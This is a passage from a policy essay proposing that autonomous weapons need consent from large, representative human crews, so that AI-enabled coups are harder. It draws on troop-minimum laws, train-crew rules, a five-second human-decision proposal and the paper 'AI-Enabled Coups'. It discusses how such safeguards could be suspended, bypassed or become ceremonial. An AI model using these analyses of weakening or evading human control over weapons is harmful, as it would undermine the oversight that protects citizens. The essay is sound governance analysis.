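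The Pentagon requested 40,100 more active-duty personnel for fiscal 2027, some of them to defend against drones. Congress could therefore pass a troop minimum now with little political difficulty, but the minimum might not survive once generals want fewer soldiers.

Congress has also used minimum troop numbers to restrain a president directly. The defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 restricted the use of funds to cut American forces in South Korea below 28,500, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump signs annual defense policy bill restricting USFK troop reduction* (2025). The administration can lift the restriction 60 days after certifying that a cut serves national security and that it has consulted allies, according to Asia News Network's *US Senate approves defence bill reinforcing 28,500-troop baseline in Korea*.

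The same act barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe without consulting allies and analysing the risks. But that limit applied only to fiscal 2026 money, which ran out on 30 September, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). By November, allies expected a much smaller cut of about 5,000 from a force of roughly 80,000, which could still leave slightly fewer than 76,000.

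The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reports that the administration could argue its review of the cuts meets Congress's conditions. It attributes the smaller cut mainly to higher European defence spending and the Pentagon's need for European bases in the war with Iran. The legal minimum may have helped, but the smaller cut is weak evidence that it works. A House draft would impose both minimums again, according to the Washington Examiner's *House NDAA safeguards troop withdrawals*.

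### Train crews

Laws on train crews have lasted longer, in some cases well after the work had disappeared. Arkansas passed crew laws in 1907 and 1913. According to the summary of a 1968 Supreme Court case on Justia, the railroads complained that the laws led to featherbedding, or paying for unneeded workers. The state defended the laws as safety measures, the summary says, and the Court let them stand. Four years later, Arkansans voted on a proposal to repeal the laws while protecting current employees' jobs and earnings, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1972)*.

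In 1936 New York set crew requirements for the diesel engines that were replacing steam. Some agencies concluded that the requirements served no useful purpose, but the state Assembly later voted 120 to 20 against repealing them (New York Court of Appeals, 1968).

Railroad firemen had tended the boilers of steam engines, but diesels had no boilers. In 1963 a federal arbitration board found that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary" and should gradually go, according to Time. California voters applied the ruling in their state through the *Railroad Anti-Featherbedding Law of 1964*, part of the state's Labor Code.

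The average American train crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. No federal rule required even two until 2024. Regulators had been considering a two-person minimum since 2013, when a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people in Quebec. They proposed a rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, but a court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the 2024 rule in August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

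Crew rules last partly because unions have a strong reason to defend them, as their members gain directly from each job a rule protects. The train drivers' union BLET praised the Trump administration for defending the Biden administration's two-person rule in court. The largest railroads had asked Trump's officials to repeal it, according to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*. American soldiers can't unionise, but National Guard associations have lobbied Congress successfully for more than a century and might defend a crew rule in the same way.

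The two-person rule for train crews also has weaknesses that a military version should avoid. Regulators can approve a one-person crew if the railroad shows that it is at least as safe as a two-person crew, and the rule does not cover remote-controlled trains. A military crew rule based on safety would lose its justification once machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so its stated purpose would have to be restraining the government.

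### The nearest proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, made a related proposal in April 2026. It wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react at once.

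ARI bases the figure on studies of how quickly people understand a situation. With less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture of it, and they gain little from more than about seven. ARI regards five seconds as a bare minimum. It also wants the military to test AI systems before buying them and to document how they fail.

The proposal is meant to catch machine errors, not to give ordinary people power over a ruler. It sets the time for each decision but not the number of people who make the decisions. One loyal officer who approved a strike every five seconds could approve 720 in an hour.

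In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and his colleagues tentatively suggest banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so the human army would have to deal with any human insurrection. They also suggest giving junior officers command of small groups of weapons, so a general would have to give orders through them to use a large force. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only if several people approved, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

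These ideas would spread control among officers and officials, but they don't require crews large or varied enough to represent the public. Nobody appears to have proposed the full policy, which would combine crews drawn from across the population, protection for people who refuse, outside inspection and the same rules for the police. The German politicians who defended the draft as a protection for democracy had some of the same aims, but they also needed the draft to supply soldiers.

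### Would rivals gain an advantage?

A rival without large crews could act faster and field more machines with the same number of people. How much this matters depends on the task. Missile defence has to react within seconds, but clearing a square or occupying a city can usually wait an hour for a crew to agree.

A state could exempt air defences, submarines and long-range missiles from a requirement for large crews, because they are of little use for governing people. The two-year limit on American army funding similarly leaves out the navy. Ground robots and small drones are harder to decide on because they are useful against both invaders and crowds.

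One compromise is to require a large crew only when these machines operate inside the country. ARI thinks the military case for autonomy is strongest when an enemy cuts the link between a weapon and its operators. A government facing protesters at home usually controls the networks, so it has much less need for machines that can act alone. But an invasion would also bring the enemy inside the country, and someone could feed a machine a false location to make it behave as though it were abroad.

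### Would soldiers die needlessly?

A law that kept infantry at the front after robots could replace them would be very hard to justify. But crew members don't have to be near the fighting. They could give or withhold consent from protected sites around the country, and would lose most of their influence only if the enemy destroyed those sites or jammed their communication links.

Distance might also change how crews decide. A soldier in a square can see that the crowd is unarmed, while a crew member far away sees whatever the commander's cameras show. Crews would need independent information, perhaps including live video that the commander could not edit.

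### Would the crews become ceremonial?

People who supervise machines tend to start approving whatever the machine recommends. ARI describes how an American Patriot air-defence unit fired by mistake during the invasion of Iraq. After an earlier accident, the army had kept launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire until a person took a deliberate step. An officer ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically.

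A crew whose consent is technically necessary still has power, even if it seldom uses it. But habit could make its members almost certain to obey. If each had a 99 per cent chance of obeying, a crew of five that needed everyone's consent would still carry out an abusive order 95 per cent of the time. The state could test for this by slipping unlawful orders into realistic exercises and publishing how many people refused. But if the tests were frequent, a crew might approve a real massacre thinking it was another exercise.

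### Could a ruler suspend the rule?

The U.S. Code's *Suspension of end-strength and other strength limitations* already lets the president waive any statutory end strength, the number of troops set by law for the end of a fiscal year, if a war or national emergency is in effect at that time. President George W. Bush invoked this power three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He and his successors renewed the underlying national emergency every year for more than two decades.

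A better rule would let only the legislature suspend the consent requirement, and only for a few weeks at a time. Engineers could also build the requirement into hardware that takes months to replace, so that a ruler could not remove it overnight. A patient ruler who controlled the factories and repair shops could still remove it, but other people would have time to notice.

*AI-Enabled Coups* offers another reason to adopt safeguards that can be removed. Many people who might seize power would do so only if they came across an easy opportunity. A crew requirement would take away some of those opportunities, even if a determined ruler could eventually get rid of it.

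### Could the crews seize power themselves?

Conscription has not reliably made coups less likely, but a crew requirement could if it let crews block an order but not issue one. The weapons would need both the crew's consent and a key from the civilian government. A general attempting a coup would then have to win over most of the crew and get the government's key.

The power to block orders can still do harm. If crews had controlled the soldiers sent to Little Rock in 1957, a minority of segregationists in the crews might have stopped the soldiers from protecting the nine Black students. A state could reduce this risk by requiring the crew's consent only for lethal force, not for guarding a school or escorting people. But police and soldiers could then do many other things without the crew's consent, such as arresting protest leaders or closing a parliament.
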